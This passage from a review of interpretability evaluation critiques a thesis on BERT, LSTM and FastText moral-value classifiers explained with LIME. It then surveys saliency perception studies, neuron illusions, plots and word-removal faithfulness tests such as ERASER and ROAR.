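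FastText was the hardest to explain. Its word weights were low, and in unclear cases LIME highlighted words such as "who", "at" and "the". The researchers report deleting such very common words, known as stop words, before training, so the tweets they gave to LIME presumably still contained them. If so, some of FastText's strange highlights may reflect words that were absent from its training data, rather than how it treats tweets with stop words removed.

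In the fifth experiment, the researchers edited sentences by hand to see whether the labels changed. Changing ordinary words did not affect the labels. Replacing an expressive word with an equally strong opposite could change the label, but negating the word with the highest weight did not always do so. Sometimes they had to change several words. When a label did change, it often became "non-moral" rather than another moral label.

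Their best-known example is "we stand against all forms of injustice". BERT correctly returned fairness, while LSTM and FastText returned cheating, apparently because of "injustice". The researchers conclude from this that only BERT handles negation properly. The result fits how FastText works. It combines word vectors with little regard to order, so it has no good way to let "against" reverse the meaning of a later word.

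Stop words complicate this example too. A standard English list published by Snowball, a text-processing project, includes "against", "no" and "not". The Delft team used a different list, from the software library spaCy, but suppose it also contains "against". If they deleted the word from the test sentence, BERT received little more than "stand forms injustice" and assigned the right label with no negation to process. If they left it in, the test sentence contained a word that was missing from the tweets used to train LSTM and FastText, but that had appeared in the general text used earlier to train BERT. The example does show that one strong word can mislead the two simpler classifiers, but showing that BERT handles negation in general would take many negated sentences, with the negating words left in throughout.

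After another edit, BERT did not behave as LIME's explanation suggested it would. BERT had labelled a tweet as both loyalty and care, with a score of 0.86 for loyalty, and LIME gave the word "unification" a weight of 0.41 towards that score. The researchers deleted the word and expected BERT to still predict loyalty, with a score of 0.86 − 0.41 = 0.45. Instead, BERT labelled the edited tweet as care and non-moral. LIME now also highlighted "prejudice" as a reason for care, although it had earlier counted the word towards loyalty.

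The loss of the loyalty label should not have been a surprise, because even a score of 0.45 would have fallen below BERT's cut-off of 0.5. LIME's weights were consistent with that loss, but they did not indicate that "non-moral" would appear or that "prejudice" would change sides. The weight of 0.41 is a kind of average over LIME's variants of the tweet, in which other words are missing too, so it need not equal the effect of deleting only "unification" from the full tweet. Subtracting a weight and checking the result is a good test of an explanation, but unfortunately the study reports it for only one tweet.

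### Was BERT the most interpretable?

Constantinescu and colleagues expected this result before they looked at any explanations. They reasoned that a classifier with a higher score has learned more about the data, so BERT's explanations should be more stable and the other two classifiers should behave partly at random. This is partly right, since a classifier that guesses has learned nothing that an explanation could describe. But LSTM and FastText weren't guessing, and accuracy is weak evidence of whether people can understand a classifier that has learned something.

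The thesis contains evidence in LSTM's favor. When LSTM's predictions were unexpected, the researchers write, looking at the word weights "explained everything". They adopted Miller's definition of interpretability, which gives a classifier that follows one word at a time a strong claim to being interpretable, because the cause of its decisions is easy to understand. Someone who had learned that "traitor" leads to "degradation" could probably predict LSTM's next mistake, while it's less clear that anyone could have predicted what BERT did without the word "unification". BERT's explanations do seem to have been plausible, but a more accurate classifier's explanations will tend to look more plausible whether or not the highlights are faithful.

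The team's choice of examples makes the comparison harder to judge. Every tweet contained a frequent word typical of some label, so tweets that express a moral view through sarcasm or implication, without the usual vocabulary, were unlikely to be selected. The team reports the results as "usually", "frequently" and "almost every time", with no counts, so BERT's highlights might have made sense in nine tweets out of ten or in six. The people judging the highlights also knew which classifier had produced them and expected a particular one to do best.

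Most of these problems would have been easy to fix. The team could have drawn 50 tweets at random, hidden the classifiers' names, mixed in some randomly highlighted words, and asked a few outsiders to rate all the explanations. That would at least have tested the claim that readers find BERT's explanations more reasonable. Later work on moral classifiers went further. *What does a Text Classifier Learn about Morality?* (Liscio, Araque and colleagues, 2023), which Constantinescu co-authored, used outside raters, and *The Quarrel of Local Post-hoc Explainers for Moral Values Classification* compared several explanation methods.

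The thesis describes its analysis as qualitative, and its final section says only that BERT "seems to be" the most interpretable and deserves further study. The abstract, however, states this conclusion as a finding.

### What classifies moral content now

LSTM and FastText are now mainly of historical interest for this task, but BERT's descendants are still in use. In June 2026, Ren and colleagues still described fine-tuned BERT as the approach researchers regard as state of the art. In September, Fu and Rizoiu compared several newer classifiers on the Twitter corpus. Mformer, which fine-tunes a variant of BERT, had the highest F1, at 0.77. Fu and Rizoiu's own system, CHARM, scored 0.72. It adapts Llama 3.1, an eight-billion-parameter language model, and learns partly from words that people marked as reasons for a label. MoralBERT, another fine-tuned model, scored 0.56. These scores are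 for five foundations with virtue and vice merged, which is an easier task than the Delft study's eleven labels, so the difference between Mformer's 0.77 and the Delft study's 0.67 doesn't measure five years of progress.

A researcher can also skip training and ask a general language model for the labels. *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that asking for all the foundations in one request works better than asking about each separately. In Fu and Rizoiu's comparison, this method scored 0.57 on the Twitter corpus with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Qwen-32B, which they prompted directly, scored 0.47. Mformer leads on this corpus partly because it was trained on it. CHARM had a higher F1 than Mformer on all eight other datasets in the comparison, and the prompted models beat both on some of them.

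Larger models look much stronger in *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025). Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick reached a balanced accuracy of 76% to 90% on the five foundations in the Twitter corpus, against 67% to 75% for the average human annotator. Balanced accuracy averages the share of tweets with a label that the classifier marks and the share of tweets without it that the classifier leaves unmarked. It can be high even when F1 is low. Claude missed only 7% of the tweets that expressed care, but it also marked 36% of those that did not. If one tweet in ten expresses care, more than three quarters of the tweets Claude marks will not express it. The study's correct answers are themselves estimates that a statistical model derived from the annotators' conflicting labels.

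Ren and colleagues deal with the conflict differently, by adding a layer to BERT that adjusts its output for each annotator and predicting each person's label instead of the majority's. This raised macro F1 from 0.63 to 0.73, averaged over five classifiers that each choose among virtue, vice and absent. They warn that a classifier trained on majority labels can look accurate without showing how much the annotators disagreed. When a classifier trained their way labels the abortion tweet as degradation for one annotator and cheating for another, a list of influential words can't fully explain the difference, because the words are the same in both cases.

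## What examples, plots and hand-edited sentences can show

Constantinescu and colleagues based most of their conclusions about interpretability on highlighted tweets, plots of word and sentence vectors, and sentences they had edited by hand. Such evidence is common. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. They found that 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples that look reasonable and that the researchers may have picked for that reason, while 58% included a quantitative test and 22% a study with users. The share relying on anecdotes alone was falling, but most papers with a quantitative test measured only one or two properties of their explanations. Those that measured just one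 often chose agreement with what people already believed, which is a form of plausibility.

A single case can show that something happens, and so refute a claim that it never does, but it can't show how often it happens. Most claims about interpretability are at least partly about frequency.

### Highlighted examples

A highlighted tweet is a good source of hypotheses. If LIME highlights "senator" in "Our own senator cheated us", the evaluator has something to check but not yet a finding, because either the classifier or the explanation method could be at fault for a strange highlight, as Nauta and colleagues point out. A sensible highlight is just as ambiguous. The earlier comparisons with random words and random highlights would expose an error.

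The problem is worse when researchers choose which examples to show. If a method's highlights make sense in 60% of tweets, a researcher who looks at ten will find about six good ones, more than enough for a figure with four examples. We therefore can't tell from four convincing examples whether a method is excellent or mediocre.

Even when a highlight is faithful, readers may misread it. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 people 150 English review sentences with the words shaded in different strengths of red. They asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence had been to the model. The shades were random, so the colour was the only real information about importance. Colour had by far the strongest effect on the ratings, but ratings also rose with word length, up to about eight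 letters, and were higher in short sentences and for words with strong positive or negative sentiment. One participant gave a red full stop only 3 out of 7, unsure why a full stop would matter. Schuff and colleagues suspect that people partly answer the easier question of which words they would have relied on themselves.

The researchers repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and then with 60 people and real Integrated Gradients scores in place of random ones. Word length distorted the ratings in all three studies. A word's position in the sentence had a significant effect only in the German study. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) found no significant effect of position with random shading on Wikipedia sentences, so the evidence for a position effect is weak.

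The shading of neighbouring words affected how important a word seemed. With random shading, a word could seem more important when the word to its left was darker and belonged to the same phrase, as "New" does in "New York". A darker neighbour from outside the phrase had the opposite effect. When the shading showed SHAP values instead, the influence within phrases came from the word to the right, so this bias would be hard to correct for in advance.

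For moral classifiers, the effect of sentiment is probably the most troublesome. "Cheated" and "senator" are equally long, but "cheated" is more emotional. If both have the same shade, readers will tend to see "cheated" as more important, which also makes the classifier look good. In the third study by Schuff and colleagues, replacing the shading with a bar chart removed the effect of word length, but most other distortions remained.

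Professional experience doesn't prevent people from accepting odd explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, along with a tool that explains it. The researchers built in six common problems. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions spike at that age. Only four participants noticed anything wrong with the spike. Another saw it and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, the participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

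In a follow-up survey of 197 people, about half saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. They had less confidence in the model than those who saw the real charts, but they found the explanations about as reasonable and were about as willing to deploy the model. The data were tables, so the exact rates may not carry over to text. The problem seems to be wider, though, since Kaur (2024) cites several studies in which practitioners and lay users misused or over-trusted interpretability tools.

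### Meaning in random directions

Researchers also use examples to work out what a part of a network does. They choose a neuron, find the sentences that activate it most strongly, and read them for a common theme. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) shows that a neuron can appear to have a clear theme in each of several datasets, even though the themes are incompatible. With questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 in BERT's last layer seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. With sentences from Wikipedia, it seemed to respond to historical events, or perhaps to sentences that begin with a date. With sentences from novels, its top examples described people taking things out of pockets and bags.

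To find out how common this was, the researchers had pairs of annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. The annotators did not know whether a set contained a direction's top examples or randomly chosen sentences.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top examples for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
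| Random draw | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The low figure for random draws shows that the annotators weren't imagining patterns everywhere. The figure for random directions is a problem, because a random direction is an arbitrary mixture of neurons and there is no reason to think it stands for a concept. If its top sentences look meaningful as often as a neuron's do, finding a theme for a neuron isn't evidence that the neuron has a special role. Across the study's four datasets, neurons had an average of 2.5 different apparent meanings each.

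Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion largely to the way BERT arranges sentences. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be similar neighbours. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the neighbours change with the dataset. Some directions have a stable relation to particular words. The researchers tested whether a word became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. This held for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single dataset, but for only 1.9% in all four datasets.

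If a neuron only appears to detect a concept, testing it on a second dataset is usually enough to show this. The Twitter corpus of moral values already contains seven domains that can be used for this test. A neuron that seems to detect betrayal in tweets about the 2016 election should also detect it in tweets about Hurricane Sandy.

Newer methods have the same weakness. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each item stands for one understandable concept. A language model then describes the texts that activate an item, and the item gets a high interpretability score if the description predicts where it will be active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied sparse autoencoders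 to language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings the scores were close to those for trained models, especially when the models were large. The descriptions may have been correct, but that isn't evidence that the network had learned anything. A random network still preserves some information about which words are in the text, and an item that responds to one word is easy to describe.

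In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used trained language models but kept parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal ones. In a separate simulation, they built artificial vectors from 3,200 features they had chosen, some much more common than others. Three of the four kinds of autoencoder they tested recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although the autoencoders accounted for about 71% of the variation in the vectors.

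### Two-dimensional plots

The standard version of BERT represents a text with 768 numbers, which must be reduced to two for a flat plot. The most popular methods for this are t-SNE and UMAP. t-SNE turns the distances between texts into probabilities that two texts are neighbours, then positions dots on the plot so that their neighbour probabilities match as closely as possible. UMAP links each text to its nearest neighbours and uses a layout meant to keep linked texts together. Both methods prioritise preserving small distances. Texts in the same tight clump therefore probably have similar original representations, but the size of a clump and the gap between two clumps may mean very little.

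Some distortion is unavoidable in a flat plot, because no more than three points on a page can all be the same distance from one another. If a classifier kept its eleven moral labels equally far apart, an accurate drawing would need ten dimensions, so any flat plot would make some labels look more closely related than others. Leavitt and Morcos give another example of how intuitions fail in high dimensions. Values from an ordinary bell curve mostly lie near its centre, but in many dimensions nearly all of them lie in a thin shell around the centre. With 768 dimensions and a standard deviation of one in each, the shell is about 28 units from the centre (the square root of 768).

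A cluster may also be real but mislabelled. When Bolukbasi and colleagues plotted BERT's sentence vectors with UMAP, the sentences grouped by the dataset they came from. Because degradation is concentrated in the #MeToo part of the Twitter corpus, an apparent cluster of degradation could be a cluster of #MeToo tweets. Colouring the dots by domain would show whether it is. Clusters also depend on the software's settings, particularly the number of neighbours, and with a low setting t-SNE can produce clumps from noise. If a cluster disappears when the evaluator changes the setting or the random starting point, it isn't worth interpreting.

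The opposite error is to conclude that information is missing because a plot shows no cluster for it. The Delft plot of BERT's vectors showed no clusters for subversion, purity or betrayal, yet BERT reached F1 scores of 0.50 to 0.56 on those labels, which it couldn't have done without some relevant information.

The best check is to train a simple classifier on the full vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues used a linear support vector machine, which separates groups with flat boundaries, and it distinguished their four datasets with high accuracy. An evaluator could do the same with moral labels and report the accuracy on held-out tweets next to the plot. This would show whether the vectors contain information about the labels, though the moral classifier might not use it.

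### Sentences edited by hand

Editing a sentence is a small experiment on the classifier. If "Our own senator cheated us" gets the label "cheating" and "Our own senator never cheated us" does not, adding "never" caused the difference, and no reader has to judge whether an explanation looks reasonable. A single failure also refutes the claim that the classifier always handles negation.

A success is harder to interpret. The classifier may have processed "never" as a negation, or it may have learned that tweets containing "never" are rarely about cheating. A second edit can distinguish the two. "Our own senator cheated us and never apologized" contains "never" but doesn't negate the cheating, so a classifier that handles negation should keep the label. If the classifier drops the label here too, it is probably reacting to the word alone.

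Looking only at labels can make a small effect seem large. With a cut-off of 0.5, an edit that lowers the score from 0.52 to 0.48 removes the label, while one that lowers it from 0.98 to 0.55 doesn't, although its effect is more than ten times as large. The evaluator should report the scores as well.

The person writing the edits can also bias the result without meaning to. People tend to write edits they expect to work, and if one fails, they try another. If each irrelevant edit independently has a 10% chance of changing the label, someone who tries ten has a 65% chance of seeing at least one change (1 − 0.9^10). Evaluators can expose this bias by writing the whole list of edits before running any of them and reporting every result. Starting from randomly sampled tweets also helps, because invented sentences tend to be shorter and clearer than real ones.

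### Falsifiable hypotheses and the value of looking

Leavitt and Morcos are the best-known critics of relying on examples and pictures. They compare visual inspection to a Rorschach test, in which people find their own expectations in an inkblot. They also warn that researchers who can choose the samples, the settings and the comparison have many chances to get the result they hoped for. They advise researchers to be more sceptical of a picture the more intuitive it is, and to turn the intuition into a hypothesis that an experiment could refute. One of their examples is a neuron that appeared to track whether a text was positive or negative. When Donnelly and Roegiest switched it off, the network could still detect sentiment almost as well.

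More recent methods, which change a model's internal state and observe the effect, come closer to this standard, but *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* describes their hypotheses as only weakly to moderately falsifiable.

The usual argument for reading individual cases is that a person can notice something nobody thought to test for, and there is good evidence for this. Researchers reading examples had noticed that many items in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary respond to just one word. Heap and colleagues turned this observation into a measure of how widely an item's activity is spread over different words. The spread increased in later layers of trained models but tended to stay low in random models. The standard scores had largely missed this difference.

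*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes how Anthropic researchers used a method that turns a model's internal states into short English descriptions. The descriptions suggested that early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 were treating an English-speaking user as Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses. It's hard to imagine anyone designing a metric for that fault in advance.

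But Šekrst and Geld criticize the method itself. During training, a description counts as good if a second model can reconstruct the internal state from it. A description can pass this test by identifying the state, even if it is wrong about what the state does. This didn't matter much for the Russian responses, because the researchers could examine the training data directly.

Leavitt and Morcos accept much of the reply, since they call intuition "an indispensable first step". The remaining disagreement is about how much a researcher may conclude before taking the next step, and here the critics seem right. People also miss errors when they look at cases. In the study by Kaur and colleagues, only one data scientist in 11 noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." were the same category, so a search that finds no errors is weak evidence that there are none. Cases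 that suggest a hypothesis also can't test it, because they will nearly always fit it.

### A stronger procedure

Suppose the claim is that readers find LIME's highlights for a moral classifier reasonable. An evaluator with a few days and some willing colleagues could test it as follows:

1. Draw the tweets at random from the collection the claim is about, leaving out any that suggested the claim. Hand-picked cases can still appear in the report, but under their own heading.
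2. Decide how many tweets to use and what counts as a failure before looking at any of them. Report a count such as "26 of 30" instead of "usually".
3. Write down predictions first. For an edited tweet, this means the expected label and roughly the expected score, as the Delft team did when it deleted "unification".
4. Use at least two raters who don't know which classifier or explanation method they are seeing, and report how often they agree. Raters differ a lot: one of the annotators in the BERT study recorded 0.56 patterns per direction and another 1.6.
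5. Mix in random explanations that are hard to recognize. They should have as many highlights as the real ones, in the same shades. Because length and sentiment affect how people read highlights, the words should also be similar in both respects. Almost any method can beat highlights on "the" and "of".
6. Publish all the cases, and discuss the worst failures in the text.

Comparing real explanations with random ones can change the conclusion considerably. If raters accept 24 of 30 real explanations but also 18 of 30 random ones, most of their approval of the real ones has nothing to do with the classifier, and with so few cases the remaining difference could be due to chance. The same sampling rules apply to a claim about what drove the label, but that claim has to be tested on the classifier rather than judged by raters.

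### What 30 clean cases can show

Suppose the evaluator checks 30 random cases and none fails. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^30. With a failure rate of 5% the probability is still 21%, so a clean sample would be no great surprise. To find the 95% upper bound, we look for the failure rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^30 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

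The data are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%, or roughly 95,000 failures in a collection of a million tweets. When a sample contains no failures, the upper bound is approximately three divided by the number of cases, which gives 10% for 30 cases and 1% for 300. If three of the 30 cases fail, the observed rate is 10%, but the upper bound rises to about 24%.

This calculation works only if the cases are a random sample and the definition of failure was fixed in advance. It gives no bound for 30 examples that a researcher chose because they looked good. The bound also applies to the collection as a whole, not to each label in it. Only 2.5% of the tweets in the moral corpus carry the label "purity", so almost half of all random samples of 30 would contain no purity tweets. An evaluator who wants to draw conclusions about purity has to draw a separate sample of tweets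 with that label.

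## Testing explanations by removing words

If a classifier labeled a text "cheating" because of the word "cheated", deleting that word should lower the label's score. Most automatic tests of faithfulness rest on this idea. The evaluator takes an explanation method's ranking of the words in a text, removes the top few (or everything except the top few), runs the classifier again and records how the label's score changes. The evaluator then repeats the test with the words in random order, because deleting almost any words can lower a score.

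These tests are inexpensive and need no human participants. *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018) found that their results correlated moderately with those of a crowdsourcing experiment. We wouldn't want a perfect correlation, since people judge explanations partly on plausibility. The harder problems are that removal tests can contradict one another and that a fall in the score can have more than one cause.

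### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets, defined two measures that are now in wide use. Let x be the text, r the rationale (the words that the explanation picks out) and m the classifier's score for the label it originally predicted:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the score fell when the rationale was removed. Low sufficiency is also good, because it means the rationale alone kept the score up. Both can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness counts against the explanation, because it means the classifier became more confident after the rationale was removed.

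The metrics' names are easy to mix up. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) describes sufficiency as the effect of removing the top-ranked tokens, but its formula keeps those tokens and removes the rest. The paper also tracks the score for the correct label instead of the predicted one, so when the classifier mislabels a tweet, the metric measures support for a label the classifier didn't choose. Anyone comparing results across papers should check the formulas.

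Suppose a classifier gives the tweet "Our own senator cheated us and lied about it" a score of 0.90 for cheating, and two explanation methods each pick out two words. The scores in this example are invented.

| Rationale | Score without it | Score with only it | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "cheated", "lied" | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| B: "cheated", "us" | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.10 |

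A scores better on comprehensiveness and B scores better on sufficiency. Neither result is a mistake, because the two metrics measure different things. Removing A ("cheated" and "lied") takes out both accusations and leaves little evidence of cheating, so A better identifies the words the label depended on, even though those words alone don't lead the classifier to assign it. B ("cheated us") is nearly enough by itself, so it better identifies the words that were enough for the label, even though "lied" still supports the label when B is removed.

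A small change in the scoring can remove the conflict. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also uses the names comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but records only whether the predicted label changes. With a cut-off of 0.5, removing A changes the label and removing B doesn't, so A still wins on comprehensiveness. But the label doesn't change when either rationale is kept alone, so B now only ties with A on sufficiency. Averaging over rationales of many lengths, as that paper does, would recover some of the lost detail.

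In any version of the test, removing more words usually lowers the score further and keeping more words usually preserves it, so a long rationale tends to do better than a short one on both measures. DeYoung and colleagues deal with this by cutting off every ranking for a dataset at the average length of the rationales that people marked in it.

### Several lengths and a random ranking

A single cut-off is arbitrary, so DeYoung and colleagues also average over several. They remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn:

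AOPC = [1 / (K + 1)] × Σₖ [ m(x) − m(x without rₖ) ]

Here rₖ is the rationale at the kth cut-off, and the sum runs from k = 0, where no words have been removed and the fall is zero, to K, the number of cut-offs. AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve", because the average corresponds roughly to the area between the original score and the curve of the score as words are removed. If the falls at the five cut-offs are 0.02, 0.10, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.55, the average is 1.32 / 6 = 0.22. The AOPC for sufficiency is calculated in the same way.

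These cut-offs suit long documents better than tweets, since 1% of a twenty-word tweet is a fifth of a word. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) instead uses steps of 10% up to 50%, so each step would remove two words from a tweet of that length.

DeYoung and colleagues computed the averaged measures for three kinds of ranking and for a random ranking, whose scores they averaged over ten runs. The table shows three of their seven datasets. In each dataset, all four rankings apply to the same classifier, a BERT model with an LSTM on top.

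| Ranking | Film reviews, comp. | Film reviews, suff. | Fact-checking, comp. | Fact-checking, suff. | Sentence pairs, comp. | Sentence pairs, suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.037 | 0.122 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.136 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.212 | 0.014 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.034 | 0.122 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

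The conflict between A and B appears here in real data. On film reviews, gradients score better than attention on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency. In fact-checking, gradients are somewhat better than random on comprehensiveness but worse than random on sufficiency, and attention is not meaningfully better than random on either. Without the random row for comparison, a reader might think 0.122 is a respectable sufficiency score.

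LIME does best in all six columns, but this may have little to do with faithfulness in general, since LIME itself works by deleting words and measuring how the classifier's score changes.

Raw scores also don't transfer between datasets. A sufficiency of 0.40 would be worse than random for film reviews but better than random for sentence pairs. Nor do scores transfer safely between labels. A classifier trained on the Twitter corpus of moral values, where about half of the tweets are "non-moral", will probably call an empty text non-moral too. If so, nearly any rationale for that label will look sufficient and hardly any will look comprehensive, regardless of the explanation method. Running the classifier on an empty text is a quick way to check whether it has this problem.

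The same caution applies to comparisons between classifiers. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, trained a multi-label classifier to predict which of ten articles a case before the European Court of Human Rights involves, then trained a second version with an added penalty meant to reduce stereotyping. Classification performance stayed the same, but the sufficiency of SHAP explanations got worse in all five training runs. A control penalty built from shuffled word pairs had the same effect, so the decline wasn't specific to stereotypes. Sufficiency alone can't show whether SHAP became less faithful or the classifier became more sensitive to being given only fragments of text, in which case SHAP may have been as faithful as before.

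### The trouble with cut-up sentences

Without rationale A, the example tweet reads "Our own senator us and about it". Like the variants that LIME creates, this doesn't resemble a real tweet, so the score may have fallen either because the evidence of cheating was gone or because the sentence was strange.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed with images how large the second effect can be. Their network classified 76.68% of ordinary photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of each picture with a constant colour. New networks trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so the damaged pictures still contained most of what a network needs, but the original network couldn't use it.

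The effect is probably smaller in text than in images, because neighbouring words repeat one another far less than neighbouring pixels do, but it's unlikely to be zero. Comparing against a random ranking helps, since random deletions produce strange sentences too, but it isn't a complete control. Deleting the only verb from a tweet may leave something odder than deleting "about", so an explanation method that happens to favour verbs would score well because it breaks the grammar.

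### Removing words and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The evaluator computes an explanation for every item in the training and test sets, replaces the top-ranked part of each item with an uninformative value, and trains a new model on the result. If the new model does worse than one trained after random removal, the parts the explanation ranked highest were informative. Because the new model was trained on altered inputs, its worse performance can't be explained by those inputs being unfamiliar.

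Testing explanations this way takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues built 540 modified image datasets and trained five networks on each. They found that basic gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop were no better than random selection at finding the informative pixels. Only two methods, both of which combine many noisy gradient estimates, clearly did better.

The more serious drawback is that ROAR no longer tests the original model. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model as well. Their own check on artificial data shows that results with and without retraining can differ. The data had 16 features, only four of which carried any information about the label, and they ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first. Without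 retraining, accuracy dropped quickly as features were removed, so the bad ranking looked good. With ROAR, accuracy held until all twelve useless features had been removed.

They present this as a success for ROAR, and it is one as a statement about the data. But all 16 features share a source of noise. A linear model trained on all of them can use the twelve "useless" features to estimate that noise and subtract it from the other four, so it will generally give them non-zero weights. Removing them without retraining takes away information the model was using. The retrained model can perform well without them, but that doesn't show that the original model didn't use them. Someone who wants to know whether a particular moral classifier relies on "senator" has the same problem, because a new classifier trained without the word may do just as well using the rest of the text.

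ROAR scores can also improve for reasons unrelated to any model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred the importance maps that explanation methods produce for images. Blurring uses neither the picture nor the model, so it can't add information about what the model relied on. Yet one kind of blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another did so in 74 of 81.

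The shape of the removed area probably explains this. A network can fill in scattered gaps from their surroundings but can't reconstruct a whole missing region. On one image collection, removing a random half of the pixels left a retrained network at 71% accuracy, while removing one random block of the same size left it at 28%. Song and colleagues tested only images. A similar bias in text might favour methods that highlight whole phrases over those that highlight scattered words, but this would need testing.

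### Recursive ROAR

Redundant words can also make a faithful explanation score poorly on ROAR. Suppose the original classifier relies on "cheated" and ignores "lied", and a faithful explanation ranks "cheated" first. When the evaluator removes "cheated" everywhere and retrains, the new classifier learns to use "lied", so accuracy barely moves. A flat ROAR curve therefore doesn't establish whether an explanation is faithful.

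Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, changed the procedure to deal with this. Recursive ROAR works as follows:

1. Train a classifier and compute an explanation for every text.
2. Replace the top 10% of tokens with a mask, a special token that stands for a hidden word. Masking, unlike deletion, keeps the length of the text the same. Length can itself be a clue to the label, and masking leaves that clue untouched.
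3. Train a new classifier on the masked texts and compute new explanations for it.
4. Mask the next 10% according to the new explanations, and repeat until everything is masked.

In the example, the second classifier's explanation should pick out "lied", which disappears in the next round. Madsen and colleagues tested this on the same artificial data, using a linear model's weights as the explanation. The recursive version of ROAR gave the same curve as the ideal removal order, and plain ROAR did worse. The two versions also differed on real hospital records from a diabetes task, which are long and repetitive. There, plain gradients passed the test only with the recursive version.

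They summarise each curve in one number, the area between the random curve and the explanation's curve divided by the area between the random curve and the performance with everything masked. Zero means no better than random, and 100% means the first round of masking removed all the information the classifier could use. The table gives some of their results for an LSTM with attention and for RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. RoBERTa has no attention column because there is no single accepted way to turn its many sets of attention weights into one score per word.

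| Task | LSTM, attention | LSTM, gradient | LSTM, Integrated Gradients | RoBERTa, gradient | RoBERTa, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 36.5% | 18.7% | −13.9% | 50.7% | 56.7% |
| Sentences from film reviews | 15.7% | 7.6% | 37.8% | 26.1% | 32.9% |
| Full film reviews | 29.8% | 3.1% | 32.5% | 25.4% | 35.1% |
| Artificial three-fact questions | 77.7% | 73.0% | 25.9% | 34.0% | −27.9% |

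No method is the most faithful for every task and model. Integrated Gradients is the best of those shown for RoBERTa on sentence pairs, but worse than random for the LSTM on the same task. It is also worse than random for RoBERTa on the artificial questions, where plain gradients do better with about a fiftieth of the computation. Attention, which earlier studies had often dismissed as unfaithful, does well on most of the tasks. Madsen and colleagues conclude that they can't recommend any method in general and that evaluators have to measure faithfulness for each combination of task and model. A good result on film reviews is therefore a reason to try a method on a moral classifier, but its faithfulness there still has to be measured.

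Recursive ROAR keeps ROAR's main weakness, which is that its results describe a type of model trained on a type of data and may not apply to the particular classifier that labelled a million tweets. It also needs explanations for the whole dataset in every round, which makes slow methods such as SHAP impractical. It still removes input according to an importance map and scores the result, so the bias that Song and colleagues found may affect it too.

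The masks can also leak the correct label. The explanations in these experiments are for that label, so the masking depends on it. If the method masks "senator" in tweets about cheating but leaves it in other tweets, the retrained classifier can learn that a visible "senator" means the tweet is not about cheating. Performance can then rise as more words are masked, as it did in a few of the experiments. Madsen and colleagues argue that leakage can only make an explanation look less faithful than it is, so a good score is safer to interpret than a bad one.

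### Classifiers trained to accept masks

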